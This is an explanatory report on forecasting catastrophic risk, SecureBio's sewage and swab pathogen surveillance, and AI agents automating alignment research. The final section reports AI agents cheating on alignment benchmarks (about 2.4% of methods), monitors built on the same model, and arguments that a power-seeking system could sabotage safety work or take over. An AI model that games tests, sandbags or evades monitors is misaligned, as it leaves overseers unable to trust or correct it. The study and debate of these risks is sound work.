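Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1%. One forecaster answers 1%, and another answers 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of ten. By the formula above, the mistake worsens the second forecaster's average score per question by (0.001 − 0.01)², or about 0.00008. That is much smaller than the score differences in the contests. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 was about 250 times as large.

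Luck makes the difference harder to detect. The second forecaster scores slightly better, by about 0.0001, when the disaster doesn't happen, and worse by about 0.018 when it does. The standard deviation of the difference on one question is therefore about 0.0018, or 22 times its average. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.0018/√*n*. For the average difference to be two standard errors from zero, √*n* must be about 44, which requires about 2,000 questions.

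The spring contest between the bots and the Pros had 99 shared questions. If each had been about an independent disaster with a 1% chance of happening, there would have been a 37% chance that none happened, and the forecaster whose estimates were ten times too low would then have won. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes overconfidence more heavily. It would reduce the number of questions needed to about 1,100, which is still far more than anyone has.

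Independent questions about disasters are also scarce. Most of a hundred questions about nuclear war in the same decade would have the same answer, because a single war would settle many of them.

The 2022 tournament had a mild form of this problem. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, and FRI attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that then didn't happen. Such a rule would have an equally good record just before a catastrophe.

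The problem has no solution for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast. Every extinction question that anyone can score will have the answer No, so a forecaster who always answers 0% will have a perfect record.

Tetlock and his colleagues accept much of this. The risk analyst Nassim Taleb had attacked superforecasting as a poor guide to extreme events, and Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that predicting such events was never the aim. Their programme was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions that resolve quickly. They try to catch most real events without many false alarms, whereas Taleb would accept many to avoid missing a danger to the whole system. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) even call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing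 useful forecasts of existential risk.

### What forecasters can do instead

One alternative is to forecast precursors, events that would come before a catastrophe and make it more likely. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance if AI systems can run a company without human help by 2030, and a 1% chance if they can't. If she gives the precursor a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. In 2030 she will learn whether to revise that estimate to 10% or 1%. A forecasting contest can test her 20%, but not the 10% or the 1%, which are the numbers people mostly disagree about.

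To find precursors that would narrow the disagreement on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people which questions resolving by 2030 would change their minds most. Some of them gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and others gave 0.12%. This is a good use of forecasters, human or machine, but it only works if the two sides expect different things to happen soon. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had made largely similar forecasts on 45 short-run indicators.

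A forecaster can also break a risk into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. He gave a 65% chance that sufficiently capable systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, 80% that there will be strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% that some will then seek power in ways that do enormous damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and together they multiply to about 14%. Critics can say which step they reject, which is an advantage over a single number. But small errors compound quickly, and raising each estimate by ten percentage points brings the result to 25%.

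Each step after the first is a conditional forecast, the chance of one thing given another, and AI systems may be weaker at these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that FRI found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems are probably better, though FRI was still working on a test to measure by how much. One of its methods uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload an old position, change one thing and see the effect.

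AI progress may be especially hard to forecast. Alexander writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, perhaps because they rely too much on how slowly things changed in the past. A system with that habit could forecast oil prices well and still rank the risk from AI too low. He also reports that FRI's experts saw little use in just telling a system to assume fast progress, because the system then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

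Researchers can check forecasts for consistency without waiting to see what happens. The superforecasters' separate estimates of extinction in the table above add up to about 0.47%, but when FRI asked them for the total they gave 1%. They may have had other dangers in mind, or the numbers may be inconsistent, though medians for a group needn't add up exactly even if each person's numbers do. Software could ask a forecasting system the same question in hundreds of ways, too many for a human panel, and flag each contradiction. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong, as they would be if a forecaster gave every risk a probability of zero.

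AI might be most useful for finding overlooked ways a catastrophe could happen. People can benefit from this without trusting a probability. If a system suggests that losing the factory that makes a certain part would stop most of the world's vaccine production, people can look up who else makes it. Biologists could check the mousepox result in a laboratory, although nobody could have scored a forecast of the plague it suggested was possible. FutureSearch's answer about colds is a small example of how this might work. One obstacle it listed was that the United States doesn't routinely count colds across its population, so even a real halving might be hard to prove. A reader can check that without deciding whether 7% was right. Forecasting contests don't score such discoveries, so an AI forecaster's leaderboard rank is a poor guide to how well it makes them.

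### Who writes the questions

A forecasting system ranks only the risks that someone asks it about, as they word the question. FRI left engineered pathogens out of the main 2022 tournament because its funders feared that discussing them would spread dangerous information. The estimates in the table come from a survey that most participants answered once, after the tournament, without months of debate. The funders' worry was reasonable, but it meant that people who were not forecasting decided that one of the most feared risks would get the least scrutiny.

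Definitions can also leave risks out. FRI counted deaths, so a permanent worldwide tyranny that killed few people would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction, although Ord would count it as existential. A system could rank every risk on FRI's list correctly without assessing the risk of such a tyranny.

People's estimates of a risk can depend on the format they are asked to use. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. An FRI employee thought that specialists and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, but nobody had tested them. Language models learn from what people write, so it would be sensible to test them the same way before relying on their estimates.

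Probabilities alone also don't determine where money should go, partly because that depends on people's values. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, they gave AI the largest share. When FRI asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on any of these risks, they put nuclear war first. Hadshar attributes the difference to their view that AI was underfunded at the time.

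Good Judgment would have decision-makers nominate the questions, as it does for its own forecasts. Those questions would be more useful than ones generated from a database of share prices, but officials and executives tend to ask about what they expect to deal with in their own jobs. AI systems may take over part of the task. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions. Mantic has worked for the British government, but Veniamin Veselovsky of the rival company Preseen says that for now the quickest buyers are usually hedge funds, which buy forecasts to make money.

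## Early warning of pandemics from sewage and nasal swabs

Health officials can miss a new disease because nobody tested for it, just as a forecasting system can miss a risk that nobody asked about. A laboratory test for influenza detects only influenza. SecureBio, a nonprofit research organisation in the Boston area, is building an early-warning system that reads the genetic material in sewage and nasal swabs to look for anything dangerous, including viruses that nobody has seen before.

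Jeff Kaufman, who leads the work, worries most about a "stealth" pandemic, in which a virus spreads without symptoms or causes what at first looks like an ordinary cold. By the time doctors noticed clusters of strange illness, a very large fraction of the population could have caught it.

### How the system works

Most of the samples are sewage, which SecureBio and its partner laboratories collect from American cities through a network called CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* describes 1,206 samples taken from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population. One sample can cover a whole city, including people who never see a doctor.

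SecureBio's staff also go to busy public places in Boston and ask passers-by to swab their noses. They collect about 30 swabs an hour and had more than 16,000 by March 2026. To save money, they pool the swabs and process each pool as a single sample.

In the laboratory, staff extract the DNA and RNA, concentrate the viruses and run the result through a sequencing machine, which reads the genetic code of short fragments. This method, called metagenomic sequencing, reads whatever genetic material is there, while PCR, the method behind many Covid tests, looks for a stretch of code chosen in advance. The Center for Health Security (2026) at Johns Hopkins University notes that metagenomic sequencing has historically been slower and more expensive than PCR, though the cost has fallen.

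Cost matters because very little of the genetic material in sewage comes from viruses that infect people. Kaufman estimates that if 1% of a city had caught Covid in the past week, about one read in ten million would come from the virus. Influenza would be ten to a hundred times rarer. CASPER makes about a billion reads per sample, so a sample would contain about 100 from Covid but only 1 to 10 from influenza. Kaufman put the list price of a billion reads at about $900. (Strictly, these are read pairs, because the machine reads each fragment from both ends.)

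In swabs pooled from 200 people, with the same 1% infected, Kaufman expects about one read in 5,000 to come from Covid, 2,000 times the share in sewage. But the pool has to include someone who is carrying the virus. If one person in 1,000 is a carrier, a pool of 200 has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999^200) of including at least one. Kaufman and Rice (2024), in *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, compared the two methods on a budget of about $1 million a year. They estimated that swabs would be about twice as sensitive for a virus shed in the same way as Covid, but warned that they knew many of the inputs only to within a factor of ten.

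Software then compares the reads with the genomes of known viruses and automatically raises an alert if it finds a dangerous one. Other programs look for signs that someone has engineered a virus. SecureBio has also worked on methods to detect sequences that become more common from week to week, as would happen if a disease were spreading. None of this requires a general AI model. Researchers at the University of Southern California have trained an AI model on the sewage data and hope to use it to recognise engineered sequences, but this is still at the research stage.

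AI already does much of the next step, reviewing the flagged reads. As the volume of data grew, even the small fraction that the software flagged threatened to overwhelm the human reviewers. According to SecureBio (2026), frontier models now review the flagged reads first, using notes on each one, a tool for searching genetic databases and written criteria. They handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. SecureBio's update gives no error rate for these reviews. An error rate would be useful because wrongly dismissing a real threat does much more harm than taking up an analyst's time with a false alarm.

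Human analysts examine what is left. They can use software to piece together the genetic material around a suspicious read. If the finding holds up, they or a partner laboratory tell the local health department. Once people know what they are looking for, PCR becomes the better tool, because laboratories can quickly scale up a test for one target.

### What it has found

By March 2026 the network had detected measles 21 times. Its first detection appears to have come from a single infected person in an area of more than a million people. Lungfish (2026), a partner laboratory, reports finding measles in the sewage of two states before anyone had reported a case to health authorities, which gave officials time to encourage vaccination.

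The sequencing can also distinguish between strains. When CASPER found mumps downstream of an international airport, the virus exactly matched a vaccine strain that doctors use outside the United States. SecureBio concluded that someone had probably been vaccinated shortly before flying in.

These results are encouraging, but measles and mumps are known viruses that a targeted test could have found. SecureBio also notes that it can't calculate its sensitivity to measles without knowing how many cases it missed. The engineered sequences it has found, all apparently harmless, are better evidence about unfamiliar threats. *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that one was a modified virus, which SecureBio traced to vaccine development near a collection site. The software had flagged this virus without being set up to look for it. In a separate test, the software also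 flagged engineered viral particles that the team had added to raw sewage.

### How many people would already have caught it

Nobody has yet used the system to catch a new pandemic, so estimates of how early it would detect one come from models. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues built one model by combining sewage data from four studies with estimates of how many people had each of 11 viruses at the time. The think tank IFP published Simon Grimm's proposal for a national system costing up to $100 million a year. *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System*, written when SecureBio's project was still called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, gives an estimate for a smaller system.

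| System | Share of people infected before detection |
|---|---|
| Sewage, three large sequencing runs a week, virus shed like influenza | about 2% of people in the monitored areas |
| Kaufman's estimate for about $10 million a year | 0.1% |
| Sewage from aircraft at six airports, $10 million a year | 0.04% of travellers |
| Swabs from travellers at 20 US airports, $44 million a year | 0.015% of travellers |

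The rows describe different groups of people, so they aren't directly comparable. An outbreak that starts far from an airport could spread widely before it reached many travellers. The estimates also come from a small group of people who have worked together, and Kaufman describes his as still very uncertain.

A separate RAND analysis, *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, compared environmental sampling with wearable sensors and symptom monitoring. Environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest, but lost its advantage when the disease was highly transmissible or caused obvious symptoms. This supports SecureBio's focus on stealth pandemics, but also means the system would add less in an outbreak that doctors would quickly notice.

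### What eleven days are worth

SecureBio's system typically takes 14 days to get from a sample to a result that someone can act on. Its fastest time, set in March 2026, is seven days. With a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, SecureBio plans to cut the usual time to three days within a year. It also plans to raise its output to an average of 80 billion read pairs a week and collect swabs in three more cities. At $900 per billion read pairs, that much sequencing would cost about $3.7 million a year.

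Early in an outbreak, infections tend to double at a steady rate. If *N* people have caught the virus when staff take the first sample that reveals it, and infections double every *T* days, *N* × 2^(*D*/*T*) will have caught it when the alarm comes *D* days later. Cutting the delay by *d* days therefore divides infections at the alarm by 2^(*d*/*T*). SecureBio's plan would shorten the delay by 11 days. The table assumes *N* = 1,000.

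| Infections double every | Infections at the alarm, 14-day delay | Infections at the alarm, 3-day delay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 16,000 | 1,800 | 8.8 times |
| 7 days | 4,000 | 1,350 | 3.0 times |
| 14 days | 2,000 | 1,160 | 1.7 times |
| 30 days | 1,380 | 1,070 | 1.3 times |

More sequencing could achieve the same reduction. Kaufman says that detecting a virus when one person in 1,000 has caught it, instead of one in 100, takes ten times as much sequencing. If infections double every three and a half days, saving 11 days this way would take about nine times as much sequencing, raising the cost from $3.7 million to roughly $33 million a year. Sensitivity matters more relative to speed when a virus spreads slowly and silently.

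AI plays only a modest part in this. SecureBio expects most of the time savings to come from moving samples faster, automating laboratory preparation and reorganising its data processing. But 80 billion read pairs a week would give reviewers many more flagged reads to check, and without AI this extra work could cancel out some of the time saved.

### After the alarm

Health officials who receive a report of an unknown virus in sewage still have to decide whether to believe it. In 2025, a contractor sequencing American sewage reported fragments of the Covid virus alongside material that looked synthetic, and said it could not rule out something malicious. The report reached public health leaders just before a holiday weekend. It was full of jargon and had no explanation of how the contractor had collected the samples. Experts took several days to establish that the sequence was a laboratory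 contaminant.

The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) uses this case to argue that, before a warning comes, officials need agreed procedures for who assesses a finding, who has the authority to act and what to tell the public. The formula for delay also applies to hesitation. If infections double every three and a half days, four days of hesitation will more than double them, however quickly the laboratory worked.

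Acting on every alarm would be a mistake too. In 2024 sewage tests in several places detected H5 bird flu, and health departments spent a lot of effort looking for human cases, but the virus had come from milk processing and from washing farm vehicles. BioWatch, a federal programme to detect biological attacks, lost the trust of state and local officials partly because of false positives. The center's more hopeful example is PulseNet, which sequences bacteria from food poisoning cases. It introduced sequencing gradually, along with standard methods and trained staff, and prevents an estimated 270,000 illnesses a year.

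Even a correct alarm that officials believe doesn't protect anyone by itself. People need masks and clean air to slow the spread, and eventually a vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants vaccines to be available much sooner. Its 100 Days Mission aims to shorten the time between identifying a threat and having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*.

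A hundred days would be extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but an outbreak can spread widely in that time. Suppose the alarm comes when 1,800 people have caught the virus, as in the best case in the table, and nobody does anything to slow it. If infections kept doubling every three and a half days, they would exceed the world's population after about 77 days. Real outbreaks slow down before that because the virus runs out of people to infect, but the vaccine would still arrive too late for most people unless masks, cleaner air and isolation had held the virus back. If those measures lengthened the doubling time to 30 days, infections would grow only tenfold in the hundred days, and the vaccine could still protect nearly everyone.

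### GPT-Rosalind and the Ebola outbreak

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that it reasons about molecules, proteins, genes and disease better than OpenAI's general models do. On 29 May the company launched Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that gives approved developers free use of the model for defensive work, such as disease monitoring and vaccine development. It also opened the model to selected agencies of the United States and its allies. OpenAI decides who qualifies for access and can withdraw it later.

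Two organisations, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, are using GPT-Rosalind to help screen DNA orders. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining whether it can help scientists choose better candidates for treatments. For early warning, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests using AI to sort through suspicious sequences and combine them with hospital and farm data. SecureBio's reviewers already use AI in a similar way, but SecureBio credits "frontier models" in general and does not mention GPT-Rosalind. A specialist model might make fewer mistakes on difficult cases, but OpenAI has not published a comparison that would show this.

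The programme began during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, which the World Health Organization had declared a public health emergency on 17 May. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the strain, Bundibugyo, had no licensed vaccine and that CEPI was using GPT-Rosalind in its work on one. Matus and Harrison (2026) later called the Ebola outbreak one of the largest on record in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*.

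Here the world knew about the disease and still lacked a vaccine. An earlier alarm might have started the search sooner, but somebody would still have had to develop, test and make the vaccine. AI may help researchers read the literature and choose what to test, but neither OpenAI's announcement nor the action plan it published in June reports that GPT-Rosalind has saved any time on an Ebola vaccine. The plan says that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems. So far, the measured gain from AI is in reviewing sequences, near the start of the response, and there is no comparable figure for the slower steps that follow.

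### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says that frontier AI "should meaningfully advantage" people who defend against biological threats. This is an aim, and showing that it has been met is much harder. The models have a lot of biological knowledge, which can help attackers as well as defenders. SecureBio, which also tests AI models, says that frontier models now score higher on its evaluations than every human expert it has tested, with each expert tested in their own field.

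There are good reasons for hope. Attackers face physical obstacles too, because high scores on a test don't give anyone a laboratory or the skill to work in one. Defenders can work openly and share their data, as CASPER does, while attackers have to hide. The same sewage samples also reveal measles and winter flu, so a city can justify paying for early warning even if it considers an attack very unlikely.

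But an attacker has to succeed only once, while defenders must run a warning system every week in a great many places and need health departments to act on its alarms. CASPER's 27 sites cover about 4% of Americans.

Vetted access might give defenders a head start, but probably a temporary one. OpenAI expects advanced biological capabilities to keep spreading, and wants to build defences before "less responsible actors" can use those capabilities. As in Forethought's argument about timing, the head start helps only if people use it well, in this case by setting up collection sites, stockpiling masks and training officials. AI can do little to speed up that work.

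Who pays for this slow work therefore matters a lot. SecureBio's system exists largely because of philanthropy. Kaufman (2026), in *Transcript*, recalls finding the idea at the top of a list of projects to reduce catastrophic biological risk. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, one of the list's two writers, leads biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving, which became the main funder of the detection work. SecureBio says it has far less money than robust protection for a whole country would take, and it hopes its results will persuade governments to pay.

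Governments have begun to invest in early warning, but unevenly. The UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, is expanding its sewage monitoring across England with £3 million over two years. The agency uses AI tools to help tell strains of norovirus apart. The British government is also putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, according to Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. In the United States, the Trump administration's budget request for 2027 would spare vaccine work and the national stockpile, but cut $356 million from the federal office for preparedness and response and end the programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies.

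## AI systems that do AI safety research

Alignment research mostly consists of reading papers, writing code, and training and testing models, so AI agents could in principle do nearly all of it. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. By contrast, many of the slow steps in stopping a pandemic are physical, such as manufacturing vaccines. In 2026 Anthropic's agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. But agents running on the same model did badly when an independent group gave them research questions that no software could score.

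### Why developers want to automate it

Frontier developers have more reason to want AI's help with loss of control than with any other existential risk. If people ever lose control of an AI system, a frontier developer will probably have trained it, and outsiders can't change how that developer trains the next one. So although developers can leave vaccines to drug companies, they have to work on alignment themselves.

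Some proponents of using AI for safety research worry that safety research will otherwise fall behind capability research. Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI does more of the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI that is safe to use helps people make the next system safe. If machines did ten years' worth of capability research in one year while people still did safety research by hand, those people would have one year, instead of ten, to prepare for the resulting systems.

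The companies make much the same argument. Anthropic writes that automating alignment research becomes more important "as AI begins to build itself". Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly that alignment "has to keep pace". This view is convenient for companies that intend to keep building AI. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research deserves a very serious effort, but one of his worries is that people will use the idea to excuse reckless development.

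Carlsmith would combine the use of AI labour for safety research with restraint in AI development. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can radically improve safety work but can't yet overpower humanity. Slowing down at that point would give people time to use AI labour on safety. An earlier pause would mostly provide time for human labour, while a later one would leave people working with systems that could take over. But Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot exists, or that developers would stay in it for long. He also grants that people are right to distrust anyone who plans to race towards dangerous capabilities and stop at the last moment.

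### Ten failures and how the agents worked on them

Anthropic published several experiments in 2026. In March Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy with little human help. In April came an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, whose agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and did better than human researchers. The August study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covers ten failures:

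| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page it is reading |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it has shown it knows to be false |
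| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The agents had to correct these failures in small models that anyone can download. For each failure, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent did the following:

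1. It read the survey and the other agents' results, and ranked a few possible methods.
2. It wrote a short paper describing its choice, which it could not change after seeing the result.
3. It submitted its code for approval to a monitor, which was also Opus 4.8.
4. It trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one AI chip.
5. It sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring and posted the result where the other agents could use it.

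The monitor rejected any method that used the test questions or copied a stronger model's behaviour. Without the rule against copying, an agent could have trained the small model to imitate Claude. That might have worked, but it wouldn't help a developer whose newest model is already the strongest, because there would be no better-behaved model for it to imitate.

Most of the remedies adapted published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Some agents got better training examples by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote, to steer it away from flattery.

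### Measuring success

Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks for each failure and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If the untrained model scores *b*, the trained model scores *s* and a perfect score is 1, the share closed is (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap.

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. It would be zero if the third benchmark hadn't improved. An agent therefore gains little by exploiting the quirks of one test. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests.

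The scoring program also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at college-level knowledge, maths or following instructions. Chen and colleagues then tested the leading methods on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI plays out difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods then tested with Petri reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents improved the models' behaviour and not just their test scores. But nobody checked whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks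 that a commercial model would normally receive.

About 2.4% of the methods involved some form of cheating. A second check after each run caught these, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a winning method. They add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a system that does try.

On Anthropic's blog, the study had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is more accurate because the agents needed someone to have already noticed each failure and built tests for it.

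### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for remedies. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

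Anthropic's example is deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the first is the average of the best results from several runs and the second is the average of all six researchers' ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which is a much smaller lead.

Even this isn't a direct comparison, as Anthropic itself says. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could try something, see the score and try again about 150 times.

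Trying so many methods also increases the effect of luck on the best score. Suppose every method is equally good, and random error in the scores has a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of 150 methods will look about five points better than it is, and the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, about two points better. The hidden benchmark guards against mistaking luck for a remedy, but the comparison with people used the scores that the agents had been trying to raise.

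Anthropic concludes, more modestly, that people could choose or build the tests, agents could search for promising methods, and people could then refine those methods. The low cost of agents is a strong argument for this. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips that train the small models. One researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

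The agents also did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them a researcher's idea to start from. But all of these agents had read the human literature, so the result doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. In one run on sycophancy without the literature survey, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29% to 21%, though a single run is weak evidence.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

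The small models in the main experiment were much weaker than the agents training them. Developers will eventually need weaker agents to train stronger models, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training.

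This is a striking result for so little data, but there are reasons for caution. Sonnet 5 is only slightly weaker than the early Opus, scoring 156 against 158 on a general capability index. The early Opus had already received some training related to alignment. Sonnet 5 was also trying to pass Petri, which had been an independent test in the main experiment. Matching the score of Anthropic's own training on these ten problems doesn't make that training unnecessary, because it has to deal with many others.

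### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a much less well-defined task. They found two groups of researchers who had each submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made it public. They then gave each paper's central question to agents running on Opus 4.8, the model in Anthropic's main experiment. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables and spreadsheets can handle. The two groups reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

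For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate budget for AI chips and full access to the web. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the engineering. Before the test, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

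The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first ones, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

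More advice didn't help much. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better experiment.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same faults. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

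Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other, probably mostly because the tasks differed. Anthropic's agents could find out within an hour or so whether an idea had worked, and if it hadn't, they could try another. In the open-ended projects, an agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question, whether a failure meant that the idea was wrong or the test too small, and when the result was worth reporting. Researchers have no score to guide these decisions as they work, so they rely on their judgement and may learn only months later that it was poor.

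Alignment research needs both kinds of work. Reducing sycophancy on a benchmark is an example of the first kind. Working out whether a model is hiding what it knows, or how people could supervise a system that understands more than they do, is much closer to the second. This work would matter most if AI became more capable than people.

### Asking an untrusted system to make its successor trustworthy

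Critics say the plan is circular. Developers want AI to solve alignment because people can't do it fast enough, but they can't safely rely on AI for this until they have aligned it. Connor Leahy and his co-authors, whom Carlsmith quotes, call this an "ordering error". The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, went further in early 2024. They thought people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter.

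Carlsmith divides the danger into three parts. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. A system that wants power may deliberately do safety work badly while doing other work well. A system capable enough to help may also be able to take over.

The plan could fail without sabotage. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, imagine each AI system helping to align the next. If the research plainly fails, the developer knows it has no solution and can stop, but if the research contains a serious mistake that neither people nor AI notice, the developer will go ahead with a dangerous system, confident that it is safe. The risk accumulates with each handover from one system to the next. If each handover had a 5% chance of such a mistake, ten handovers would have about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^10), assuming the mistakes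 were independent and nobody caught them later.

One reply is that checking work is often easier than producing it. A sudoku that may take an hour to solve takes a minute to check. Kirgis and colleagues found something like this when the AI reviewers saw faults that the agents couldn't fix. But because both papers were bad, nobody could tell whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper. And checking is easy only when people know what a correct answer looks like. An argument that a new system is safe can be correct at every step and still omit a danger that nobody thought of.

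Another reply is to rely on weaker systems that people have good reason to trust. A model too limited to be dangerous could check the work of a stronger one, or help train it, as Sonnet 5 did with Opus. People could check the first system, and each system could then help them check the next. This would break the circle if every step were small enough. However, the monitors in Anthropic's main experiment were the same model as the researchers, so the experiment didn't test whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Developers also can't assume that agents they trust individually will behave as well together. Anthropic found in another study that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

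Developers could also give AI only work that people can verify. Anthropic's August study did this with tests fixed in advance. In a follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests that agents doing experimental work could test and improve the methods people use to check AI, such as tools for seeing what happens inside a model. People could then verify more work and hand over a little more of the research. This seems the most promising reply, because the agents would start by reducing people's need to trust them.

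Automated safety research may be slow, though. An agent can try hundreds of remedies if each takes half an hour, but Chen and colleagues expect some of the worst failures to appear only when a system has worked on its own for days. Each attempt to fix those failures would take much longer. Capability researchers usually get clearer and quicker feedback, so their work could still advance faster.

The problem is therefore less circular than the critics suggest, because people can use a system's work without trusting the system, as long as they can check the result. But the most valuable research is also the hardest to check.

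### Who chooses the research

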